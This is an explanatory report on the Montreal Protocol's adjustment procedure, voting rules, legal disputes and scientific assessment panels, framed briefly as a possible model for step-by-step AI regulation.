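# Adjustment procedures and scientific assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol, and what they suggest for AI rules

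## What did the 1987 ozone treaty require, and why was it not enough?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits the production and consumption of industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Its first limits were modest, requiring a 50 per cent cut in five chemicals over about a decade and a freeze on three others. But it also allowed member countries to tighten these limits later, based on regular expert reviews, and they did so within three years.

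### How CFCs and halons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. Even there, only a few thousand of every billion air molecules are ozone. This layer shields the surface from harmful ultraviolet radiation. Salawitch, McBride and colleagues (2023) explain in *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* that a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts and harm farming and wild ecosystems.

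Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Industrial chemists developed the first one in 1928 to replace hazardous gases, such as sulfur dioxide, in home refrigerators. CFCs were nonflammable, nontoxic and cheap, and by the 1970s manufacturers also used them in air conditioning, foams, solvents and medical products. Yet over half of production went to personal-care spray cans, noisemakers, dust blowers and toys, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* (1999) classed as "lower-value" applications. Alternatives existed for these, but manufacturers had little financial reason to look for them. Halons are related compounds that contain bromine. They put out fires, and buyers used them to protect large computer rooms, military hardware and aircraft engines.

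CFCs hardly react with anything, which is why they were safe in a kitchen. It is also why nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where the sun's ultraviolet radiation is strong enough to split them and free their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom then goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can start again. Each chlorine atom destroys roughly 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a Columbia University lecture slide. Bromine is about 60 times as effective as chlorine at destroying ozone, atom for atom.

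These gases also stay in the air for decades. Atmospheric chemists define a gas's lifetime as the time it takes for about 63 per cent of it to disappear, and Salawitch and colleagues list lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11, 102 years for CFC-12 and 72 years for halon-1301. Of every tonne of CFC-12 that leaked out in 1987, roughly 600 kilograms will still be in the air in 2037. If a government waits ten years to act, the gases emitted in that time will therefore add to the stock already in the air and keep doing damage for decades afterwards.

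### From a hypothesis to a treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs might thin the ozone layer in this way. Their prediction was based on laboratory chemistry. Over the next decade researchers found CFCs in the stratosphere in the predicted quantities, observed the key chlorine compound directly, and recorded CFC and halon concentrations rising by several per cent a year. In 1985 they still had not measured a loss of ozone that they could distinguish from natural variation and attribute to CFCs.

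In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on observation, research and the exchange of information, but set no limits on any chemical. Negotiators had considered limits. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) records their instructions to complete the convention as far as possible and continue drafting a possible protocol on CFCs. The negotiators could not agree on the protocol, so the convention was signed without one.

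The paper reporting the Antarctic ozone hole appeared in the journal *Nature* two months after the Vienna meeting, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. A large part of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each southern spring, which no one had expected. Researchers did not establish that chlorine and bromine were responsible until about 1989, so the delegates who began work on a protocol in December 1986 knew of an alarming loss but had no agreed explanation for it.

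The negotiators finished the treaty in nine months. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) lists 55 states as participants in the closing conference, with Greenpeace, DuPont's Canadian company and the United States Air Force among the observers. Twenty-four of those states and the European Economic Community signed the treaty on the day it was adopted.

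### The limits of 1987

The original text, reprinted by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covered two groups of "controlled substances", the chemicals listed in its annex. Group I contained five CFCs (11, 12, 113, 114 and 115), and Group II contained three halons (1211, 1301 and 2402). Each country measured its cuts against its own 1986 level.

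| Step | Most countries | Developing countries entitled to a delay |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs frozen at the base level | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| CFCs down to 80 per cent | July 1993 | July 2003 |
| CFCs down to 50 per cent | July 1998 | July 2008 |
| Halons frozen at the base level | January 1992 | January 2002 |

The dates in the right-hand column follow from Article 5 of the treaty, and the countries they apply to are still called Article 5 parties, "party" being the legal word for a member of a treaty. To qualify in 1987, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per head each year. It could then delay every step by ten years, and its consumption could grow in the meantime as long as it stayed under the same limit, which comes to 30,000 tonnes a year for a country of 100 million people. Each country's base level would be its average for 1995 to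 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per head if that was lower. The argument for this leniency was fairness. During the talks, Argentina's delegate argued that industrialised countries used several times as much per head and had caused more than 80 per cent of the pollution.

The limits applied to production and to consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Canada had wanted to limit emissions, which are what harm the ozone layer. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records the objection that the gas in a refrigerator may escape years after it was made, so nobody could estimate a given year's emissions accurately. The Canadian expert replied that the delay hardly matters for a gas that stays in the air far longer, which seems right as chemistry. But governments can count what leaves a factory or crosses a border, and the treaty limited those quantities instead.

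### Weighted tonnes

Some CFCs destroy more ozone per tonne than others, so the treaty uses each chemical's ozone-depleting potential to count them in a common unit. This potential is the ozone loss that a given mass of the chemical causes, divided by the loss from the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has a potential of 1. UNEP's *Annex A* also gives 1.0 for CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 for CFC-113, 0.6 for CFC-115, and 3.0 to 10.0 for the halons.

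A country's *calculated level* for a group is its yearly tonnage of each chemical, multiplied by that chemical's potential and added up:

calculated level = Σ (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential)

Suppose a country consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11, 50 tonnes of CFC-113 and 20 tonnes of CFC-115 in 1986. Its calculated level was 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6 = 152 weighted tonnes, so a 50 per cent limit would be 76. The country could choose how to reach that limit. It could give up CFC-113 and CFC-115 altogether, which would save 52 weighted tonnes, and cut CFC-11 from 100 tonnes to 76. If its electronics firms needed CFC-113 as a solvent, it could instead leave those two alone and cut CFC-11 to 24 tonnes, perhaps by banning spray cans. Both options total 76 weighted tonnes and, as far as the ozone-depletion potentials are accurate, do the same harm to the ozone layer. But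 a country could not offset extra halons with a deeper cut in CFCs, because the treaty limited the two groups separately.

The treaty's ozone-depleting potentials were provisional. The conference adopted the text with the figure for halon-2402 still "to be determined", and a footnote in the annex describes all the values as estimates that the parties would review and revise. Salawitch and colleagues now estimate halon-1301's potential at 17, compared with 10 in the treaty.

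### Why the cut was no larger

Several governments wanted a cut much deeper than half. In December 1986 the United States suggested a freeze followed by reductions of as much as 95 per cent. The following April, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, proposed a freeze in 1990 and then a cut of 20 per cent every two years, which would have ended production by 2000. The European Community offered a freeze and a single automatic cut of 20 per cent. The treaty's cut of 50 per cent by 1998 lies between these positions, and it is hard to find any other basis for the figure. No delegate in the April debate argued that halving production would be enough to protect the ozone layer.

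The Community defended its figure of 20 per cent as the strictest level that the largest number of countries would accept. Its delegate said going further would be pointless if important producers then refused to sign. Japan and the Soviet Union argued much the same. The argument was self-interested, since the Community was a large producer, but it had some merit because a CFC molecule does the same damage whichever country it comes from.

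The science could also support a moderate view. Tolba had worried that European and American delegates were leaving the talks with different forecasts, and that the disagreement would become an excuse for doing nothing. So UNEP brought the main modelling groups together at Würzburg in April 1987 and had them run the same nine scenarios. Their results agreed closely, which removed that excuse. The models also predicted that a true global freeze on CFC emissions would hold ozone loss below 2 per cent by 2050. Anyone who took that forecast at face value could think a 50 per cent cut was more than enough.

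West Germany's delegate conceded that nobody had strictly proved a link between CFC emissions and harm to human health. But he said the delays in the system were so long that proof would most likely come too late for effective countermeasures.

The list of chemicals was short because UNEP's governing council had asked for a protocol on CFCs, and at the December session about half the delegates who spoke on the point held that the group had no authority to discuss anything else. Negotiators added halons late. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987), written two months before the conference, still has a footnote on whether the treaty should cover them at all. The treaty left out carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents that rank with the CFCs among the main human sources of chlorine in the stratosphere.

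### Why half was not enough

Even if the world halves its emissions of a long-lived gas, the concentration can keep rising. A gas with a lifetime of about 100 years loses around 1 per cent of its amount each year. Suppose yearly emissions equal 4 per cent of the amount already in the air, which is plausible because the real concentrations were growing by several per cent a year. Freezing emissions would then let the concentration climb until losses matched emissions, at four times the starting level. Halving them would still let it climb to twice the starting level. Holding the concentration steady would take a cut of 75 per cent, and lowering it would take a larger one.

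The treaty also did not require a global halving. Developing countries could increase their consumption for ten years, and producers elsewhere could exceed their own production limits by 10 per cent of the 1986 level, rising to 15 per cent at the last step, partly to supply them. Some of the largest countries were not members. The list of signatures and accessions in the 1990 British printing has no entry for China, India or Brazil. The reassuring forecast from Würzburg assumed a truly global freeze and came from a field that had failed to foresee the Antarctic hole.

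The negotiators knew they were guessing. Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, told the April session that only a step-by-step approach was feasible, since the delegates could not settle in detail what should happen ten or more years later. Regular review was one of the few things in every serious proposal, and delegates who disagreed about the final goal could all accept it. The United States wanted it so that deep cuts would rest on current evidence, and the Community wanted it so that nobody had to promise deep cuts yet. Sweden's delegate liked Tolba's plan because it pointed to a complete phase-out but had "timely control stations" along the way.

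The final text favours strictness in at least one part of the review. The 50 per cent cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided to stop it. The July draft had required opponents to account for only half of world consumption. A country that came to doubt the second cut would therefore need a very large coalition to stop it, and the preamble already gave the eventual elimination of these chemicals as the treaty's objective.

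Three terms recur in the treaty's later history. An *adjustment* is a decision by the parties to change the limits or dates for chemicals already on the list. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, it binds all parties without ratification, the formal consent that each country gives to a treaty through its own parliament or government. An *amendment* changes the treaty itself, for example by adding a chemical, and binds only the countries that ratify it. The *assessment panels* are groups of experts who report to the parties on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics, so that the parties can reassess the limits at least every four years, beginning in 1990.

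Governments that want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty, because they would be writing rules for systems that do not exist yet. If AI capabilities rise in steps, could the rules start modest and tighten in steps too, with expert reviews at fixed intervals and decisions that bind every member at once? The ozone treaty is the obvious place to look for evidence, because its members have worked this way since 1990.

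## How does an adjustment bind countries without ratification?

Every country that joins the Montreal Protocol accepts Article 2(9), the paragraph on adjustments. By ratifying the treaty once, a government therefore agrees to later cuts whose size it does not yet know and which its own delegates may oppose.

### The six steps

Under the treaty's current text, an adjustment goes through these steps:

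1. The assessment panels report under Article 6, and the parties must base any adjustment on their findings.
2. The secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. At the meeting the parties try to reach consensus, which in treaty practice means that nobody formally objects.
4. If all efforts at consensus fail, the parties can vote.
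5. The depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's legal records (here the UN Secretary-General), notifies every party of the decision.
6. The new limits take effect six months after that notice goes out, unless the parties chose a different date.

No step involves a national parliament, and none lets a country declare that the decision does not apply to it.

The waiting periods add up to a little over a year. For a meeting in early November, the secretariat must send out proposals by early May. Delegates can debate them at the summer session of the parties' working group (mid-July in 2026) and again in November. The limits can become law the following year. The advance notice also serves part of the purpose of ratification, because a government that dislikes a proposal has half a year to consult its ministries, its manufacturers and, if it wishes, its parliament before its delegates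 must take a position.

The parties have adjusted the treaty at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The gaps between these meetings range from two to eleven years, so adjustments have not followed the four-year review cycle.

### What an adjustment can and cannot change

The parties can use an adjustment to change the scope, amount and timing of the limits on production and consumption, but they need an amendment to bring a new substance under the treaty. In 1992 they used an amendment to add methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting. In 1997 they used an adjustment to require developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005.

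The parties can also adjust a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which changes how much of it a country can use in exchange for cutting another chemical in the same group. The country in the earlier example had a base level of 152 weighted tonnes and used 50 tonnes of CFC-113. If the parties raised CFC-113's potential from 0.8 to 1.0, the base level would rise to 162, and a 50 per cent limit would rise from 76 to 81. But giving up CFC-113 would now cut the country's total by 50 weighted tonnes instead of 40, so it would have more reason to start with its solvent users. An amendment that entered into force in 2019 also lets the parties adjust global warming potentials, the equivalent weights for greenhouse gases.

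Adding a chemical requires an amendment under Article 2(10), and so does any new kind of duty. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) added chemicals, required parties to report data on them, banned trade in them with countries outside the treaty, and created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. A 1997 amendment introduced licences for imports and exports. An adjustment also cannot change the voting rule for adjustments.

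The 1987 text was unclear about how the parties could add new chemicals. It required them to use the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure, which involves ratification. But another clause, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) reprints in brackets, made such decisions effective once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted them. Read on its own, that clause seems to let a vote impose controls on a new chemical for all parties. The London Amendment deleted it.

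Article 2(9) does not require an adjustment to be stricter than what it replaces. In 2018 the parties adjusted the schedule for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder ozone-depleting chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, and one effect was to allow small quantities after 2020 for servicing existing fire-fighting equipment. If adjustments have mostly made controls stricter, that is because of how the parties have used the procedure.

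An adjustment also does not bind a country that never accepted limits on the chemical. In 1992 the parties adjusted the dates for the chemicals that the London Amendment had added, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists these changes separately. Only 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment by the end of July 1993. For the others, the 1992 adjustments applied only to the original CFCs and halons.

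### The two routes by date

At Copenhagen in November 1992 the parties used both routes at the same meeting, so the dates are easy to compare.

| | Copenhagen adjustments | Copenhagen Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties agreed | Earlier deadlines for chemicals already listed | Limits on further chemicals, including HCFCs and methyl bromide |
| Further condition | Notice from the depositary | Twenty ratifications |
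| In force | 22 September 1993 | 14 June 1994 |
| Countries bound on that date | All parties | Only those that had ratified |

The adjustments took effect ten months after the meeting ended. Six of those months were the standard waiting period, which implies that the depositary took about four months to send out the notice. The whole process took 16 months from the May 1992 deadline for circulating proposals.

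The Copenhagen Amendment took almost 19 months to enter into force. The parties had hoped for 1 January 1994, but too few countries had ratified it by then. A nine-month gap between the routes would hardly matter for gases that stay in the air for decades. The bigger difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that an amendment binds the remaining countries one at a time, as each ratifies it. At every yearly meeting from 1993 to 2012, the parties adopted a decision on ratification that covered the Copenhagen Amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's list.

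The Kigali Amendment, which limits a family of refrigerants called hydrofluorocarbons, has followed the same pattern. The parties adopted it in October 2016, and it entered into force at the start of 2019. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026.

Countries do have a reason to ratify quickly. Under the London Amendment, a country that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for trade in that chemical, and the parties must ban such trade with outsiders. This gives countries that depend on imports a stronger reason to ratify than it gives countries that can make what they need at home.

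### How the votes would count

Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few heavy users that together consumed more than half could therefore block any adjustment, however many smaller countries wanted it. In 1987 the heavy users were industrialised countries. Developing countries could help supply the two-thirds, but they consumed too little to help much in meeting the consumption requirement.

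The London Amendment kept the two-thirds majority but replaced the consumption test. The parties in favour must now include a majority of the developing (Article 5) parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting.

Suppose 60 developing parties and 40 others vote. Write *D* for the votes in favour from developing parties and *O* for those from the others. The adjustment passes if all three of these hold:

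D + O ≥ 67

D ≥ 31

O ≥ 21

If all 60 developing parties and seven of the others voted in favour, the adjustment would have the 67 votes needed for two-thirds, but it would still fail because it also needs a majority of the others, or 21 of the 40. If all 40 of the others were in favour, 27 developing parties would be enough to reach two-thirds, but the adjustment would still need 31 for a majority of that group. Twenty non-developing parties can block an adjustment, as can 30 developing parties or any 34 parties. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a government with doubts can abstain and let a proposal through without supporting it.

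The new rule protects each group from the other and removes the special protection for large consumers, so a country that uses a fifth of the world's supply has one vote, like every other country.

The new rule came in an amendment, so it bound only the countries that had ratified that amendment, and the 1993 handbook printed both versions. For some years, a close vote could have started an argument about which rule applied, but no such argument arose.

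### What an unused vote does to bargaining

As of July 2026, the parties had never voted on anything, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). They came close that month over a seat on the Implementation Committee, the ten-member body that deals with countries in breach of their obligations. The Eastern European countries had failed to agree on a nominee in November 2025, and the committee could not meet without a full membership. The parties called an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok to fill the seat, and Megumi Seki, who heads the secretariat, hoped they would reach consensus there and avoid a vote.

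UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that Uzbekistan withdrew its nomination in favour of Azerbaijan's, and that the parties then elected all five nominees by acclamation at the 50-minute meeting.

A voting rule can influence negotiations even if nobody uses it. When decisions require consensus, one determined country can block agreement until it gets what it wants. Under Article 2(9), the others might outvote that country, leaving it with the new limit and no concession. It does better to negotiate a concession, such as a later date or an exemption for some use, and then join the agreement. The Bangkok episode is at least consistent with this, since the dispute had lasted eight months and ended on the day when a vote was possible.

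But the threat of a vote may be weak, because nobody has carried it out since the treaty entered into force in 1989. A majority that called a vote would give up a custom that protects each of its members on some other issue. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) describes delegates in general as relieved to have avoided the vote, which suggests that the majority dreaded it too. If the holdout knows this, the threat is weaker still.

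More often, disagreement leads to no action. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties adopted 22 decisions at their November 2026 meeting but made none on new atmospheric monitoring stations, because they could not agree on terms for the countries that might host them. They also postponed measures on licensing and illegal trade until the following year. These were ordinary decisions, not adjustments, but the parties have the same habits when negotiating both, and many of the delegates are the same.

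In practice, an adjustment probably needs much more support than two-thirds. It needs terms that the most reluctant party can accept, given some small chance that the others will lose patience and call a vote. This makes the procedure slower and milder than the treaty's text suggests. Seeking wide agreement also helps enforcement, because the treaty relies on each government to enforce the limits at home, and a government that agreed to a limit is more likely to enforce it than one that lost a vote.

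### No opt-out, and how other treaties differ

Article 18 prohibits reservations, which let a country join a treaty while exempting itself from part of it. A party that objects to an adjustment can therefore avoid it only by leaving the treaty altogether. Article 19 allows this on one year's notice, once four years have passed since the party took on the first CFC limit. No party has left, and the remaining parties would have to stop trading controlled chemicals with any that did.

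Several other treaties let their members update technical rules without a new round of ratification. They make different compromises.

| Procedure | Can members add new items? | Can a country opt out? | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | No | No | Six months after notice, unless the parties choose another date |
| Shipping safety (SOLAS) | Yes | Yes, by objecting in time | About 18 months after notice |
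| Wildlife trade (CITES) | Yes | Yes, by entering a reservation | 90 days after the meeting |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Yes | No | Normally 180 days after notice of approval |

Shipping treaties use *tacit acceptance*, in which silence counts as consent. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS), a committee of the International Maritime Organization adopts changes to the technical rules by a two-thirds vote. A change takes effect after a fixed period unless objections come from more than a third of the member countries, or from countries with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A country that objects in time is not bound by the change. Governments introduced this method after amendments to the previous convention had repeatedly failed to collect enough ratifications, a problem that the ozone treaty's adjustments also avoid. Like the consumption test of 1987, the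 tonnage test gives the largest industrial interests a way to stop a change.

CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, lets a two-thirds majority add a species to its main lists. The listing takes effect after 90 days for all members except those that enter a reservation within that time, which are treated as non-members for trade in that species. Japan, Norway and Iceland have kept reservations on several whales, so the rule sometimes does not bind the countries with the strongest commercial interest. If a CFC adjustment had allowed the same reservations, it might not have bound some of the main producers.

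The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to the ozone model and in one way goes further. Its members can add chemicals to the schedules, the lists that determine what countries must declare and open to inspection. If the organisation's executive council recommends a change and no country objects within 90 days, the change is adopted. If a country objects, the full conference decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Either way, the result binds all members. In November 2019 the conference used this procedure to add the Novichok family of nerve agents, and the additions took effect in June 2020.

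Countries accept a stronger power over nerve agents than over refrigerants, probably because the Chemical Weapons Convention already bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on the schedules. A new listing mostly adds controls and inspections to that ban. Adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol creates a limit where there was none, possibly on a product worth billions, and the parties still require ratification for that step.

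### The objection from consent

International law ordinarily binds a country only to rules it has accepted. An adjustment seems to break this principle. A parliament that approved the treaty in 1988 approved a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998. By 1996 its country had to stop consuming them, apart from exempted uses. Civil servants and ministers had agreed to this stricter limit at an international meeting, and the parliament had not necessarily voted on it. Even when every government consents, as all have so far, the procedure moves power from legislatures to executives.

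The usual answer is that countries consented in advance by ratifying a treaty that contained Article 2(9). Wiersema (2013) similarly argues in *The New International Law Makers?* that decisions of treaty meetings, including those on ozone limits, mean little apart from the obligations that the parties had already accepted in the treaty.

The argument is stronger the more a country could foresee. Agreeing to a procedure is different from agreeing to whatever comes out of it, and open-ended consent would be weak. But the Montreal Protocol limits what an adjustment can do, so a parliament that read the treaty carefully knew the worst case. An adjustment can only affect chemicals that the country has already accepted as controlled, and the lowest possible limit is zero. The 1987 preamble even gave elimination as the final objective.

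The reply is weaker on timing. The notice periods are the only limit Article 2(9) sets on how fast the parties may move, and a ban in four years can affect a manufacturer very differently from a ban in ten. Withdrawal does not help much, since it takes a year and the country would lose its trade in these chemicals.

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, the US Congress defined the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments adopted by the parties, but amendments only after they had entered into force. In effect, Congress consented to adjustments in advance. It was more cautious about methyl bromide. After the 1997 adjustment, it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to follow the treaty's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and to be no stricter. If the parties had later set an earlier phase-out date, international law would have bound the United States to it while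 the country's own statute still held the EPA to the old schedule.

### What a US court held about parties' decisions

The best-known court case on the subject also involved methyl bromide. It concerned ordinary decisions of the parties rather than an adjustment, though commentators sometimes confuse the two.

The 1997 adjustment ended most use of methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005 but let the parties permit whatever they agreed was necessary for "critical uses". The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes. The parties deadlocked over the requests in November 2003 and settled them at an extraordinary meeting the following March. They allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly made or imported and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also said each country should take its stocks into account and use all feasible means to keep the quantity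 down.

The EPA then issued a rule that authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency should have reduced new production to account for the American stockpile, which seems to have been at least as large as the whole critical-use allowance for 2005. An expert for the group estimated that the new production would lead to more than ten deaths and over 2,000 non-fatal cases of skin cancer.

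In August 2006, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the environmental group in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. So even if the EPA's rule conflicted with those decisions, the rule did not break American law.

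The judges reasoned that the treaty's critical-use clause was an agreement to agree later, with no details for the decisions to interpret. By analogy, if the members of a treaty to save fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American law had changed. The judges also noted that the other parties had not taken action against the United States. Finally, they saw a constitutional danger in treating the decisions as law, because Congress would then have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval.

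The legal scholar Julian Ku, whose work the court cited, stressed this constitutional passage. Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006) presents the ruling as rejecting what the court suggested would be an impermissible delegation. Duncan Hollis disagreed, pointing out in Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) that the judges had avoided the constitutional question by treating the decisions as political commitments. The opinion supports Hollis on this, since the judges wrote that they did not need to confront the issue. One of them, Harry Edwards, wrote separately to stress how narrow the holding was.

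Hollis thought the court was wrong about the decisions as well. A decision can bind a country under international law even if its own courts will not enforce it, but the judges had written as though an unenforceable decision could not be binding. As a lawyer for the American delegation in 2003 and 2004, he had never heard anybody suggest that the decisions had no legal force. His criticism seems right. The court's evidence that the parties saw the decisions as merely political was weak, because their failure to complain could equally mean that they thought the United States was complying.

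Adjustments have a firmer legal basis. Article 2(9) expressly makes them binding, and Congress included them in its definition of the treaty. Both sides in the case agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to rule on adjustments. But its constitutional concern remains. John Knox, another international lawyer, asked in a reply to Hollis what the same judges would do if somebody sued the EPA for ignoring an adjustment. They could hardly call it a political commitment, given the treaty's wording, and would then have to face the question of delegation they avoided in 2006.

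## Who sits on the assessment panels, and how does their advice reach negotiators?

The parties must base every adjustment on the assessment panels' findings, so the people who write those findings have some influence over every member country's limits. The treaty covers the panels in three sentences. The current text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, requires the parties to convene the panels at least a year before each four-yearly review and to decide their membership and tasks. The panels then have a year to report their conclusions through the secretariat.

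Under Article 6, the parties make the assessment, although people now usually use the word to mean the panels' reports. Governments judge whether the limits are strict enough, based on what the experts report.

### The four panels of 1988–89

Governments set up the first panels before the treaty was in force. A working group in The Hague created four in October 1988, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the parties approved them at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. A summary of all four reports, UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), was ready by late July, so delegates could use the findings in negotiations for most of a year before the London meeting in June 1990. If the experts had started only after Helsinki and taken their full year, they would have reported a month before London.

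The science report involved 136 scientists from 25 countries. Of these, 87 helped to write it and 78 reviewed it, so at least 29 did both, presumably on different chapters. On the technology panel, 110 experts from 22 countries wrote five detailed reports, covering refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons, and even more people reviewed them. Twenty scientists wrote the environmental effects panel's report, and 24 experts wrote the economics panel's report.

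Everyone who chaired a panel or one of the five technical reports came from western Europe or North America. Stephen Andersen of the US Environmental Protection Agency co-chaired both the technology and economics panels and chaired the solvents report. The regional imbalance was an awkward start for a treaty that needed China, India and Brazil to join, and today's rules are meant to prevent it.

After 1990 the technology and economics panels merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, called the technology panel below. Their subjects were hard to separate, since a factory owner who asks whether a substitute for CFC-113 exists also wants to know what it costs.

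### How the three panels work

The three panels prepare their reports differently. Albritton and Kuijpers (1999), in *Synthesis of the Reports*, described the methods behind the 1998 assessments.

| | Science | Environmental effects | Technology and economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the report | Authors chosen by the panel's co-chairs | The panel's 25 members, with some co-authors | Standing committees for each industrial sector |
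| Who reviewed the drafts | Several reviewers per chapter by mail, then a week-long meeting | The other chapter authors, then outside scientists | Mostly specialists in each sector, then the panel |
| People involved | 304 from 35 countries | 102 from 31 countries | 230 from 46 countries |
| Length | About 750 pages | About 200 pages | About 300 pages |

The science panel's four co-chairs planned the report with advice from a steering group of researchers. At a week-long meeting, the scientists agreed on each chapter's conclusions and finished the executive summary themselves. This gave them more freedom than scientists writing for the UN climate panel, whose report summaries governments approve line by line.

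The members of the effects panel were mainly photobiologists and photochemists at universities and research institutes. They met at least once a year between the big assessments and told the parties about new findings.

The technology panel has the most detailed rules, probably because companies have the most money at stake in its conclusions. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* describes these rules. Governments nominate the panel's 18 to 22 members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for terms of up to four years, with no limit on reappointment. Most members also co-chair one of the *technical options committees*, which cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical uses and chemicals, and refrigeration. Each committee should have about 20 members, appointed by its co-chairs after consulting the government of each expert's country.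 About half the seats on the panel and its committees are meant to go to people from developing countries.

Governments have a say in who joins the panels but are not supposed to direct their work. People who currently represent a government in the treaty's negotiations cannot serve, and members may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups.

The committees write their reports by consensus and must include minority views. The panel reviews each report and can add comments, but it can change the text only to fix the language or to correct facts with the agreement of the committee's co-chairs. Meetings are closed to observers and drafts are confidential. Outsiders can submit information beforehand and comment on the published report, and the co-chairs must answer them.

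In addition to its four-yearly assessment, the technology panel publishes a progress report each May or June, in time for the parties' mid-year working group meeting. It also produces separate studies when the parties ask for them.

### From a request to a decision

One recent study was about the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs under the treaty. Donors top up the fund every three years, and the parties first ask the technology panel how much money the fund will need.

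The parties made the latest request in Nairobi in November 2025 and spent most of the week on its wording, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). One dispute was over whether the panel should estimate the cost of digital tools for technicians who service cooling equipment. The panel warned delegates not to expect estimates on such a complex matter without enough information. The parties compromised by asking it to "take into account" these tools. They also prescribed much of the method, requiring the panel to work out what countries would need to comply with their limits, using a range of costs from past projects.

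A task force of the panel reported in May 2026 that the fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029. Delegates questioned its members at the working group's July session in Bangkok, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported the answers. When Japan raised the estimate's assumption that 19 developing countries would ratify the Kigali Amendment, the panel conceded that it was optimistic. The panel told the United States that it had calculated the required cuts from each country's baseline instead of its actual consumption, because the parties had instructed it to. It told Lebanon that the estimate did not include digital tools after all, because there was no method for costing them.

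Donor countries thought the range was too high, while many developing countries wanted it to cover more. After negotiating until Friday evening, the delegates agreed on a list of further calculations for the panel. allAfrica reported from the November meeting in Kigali that the new estimate was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, about 4 per cent lower at each end. The parties then settled on $695 million, which the Ozone Secretariat breaks down into $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier funding.

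The fund received 57 per cent of the lowest amount in the panel's estimate. In July, Australia and the United States had argued that the previous round of funding far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the large carryover gives that argument some support, so the shortfall may not mean that governments ignored their experts. The panel had estimated the cost of compliance by a method the parties chose, and it had no say in how much the donors were willing to pay.

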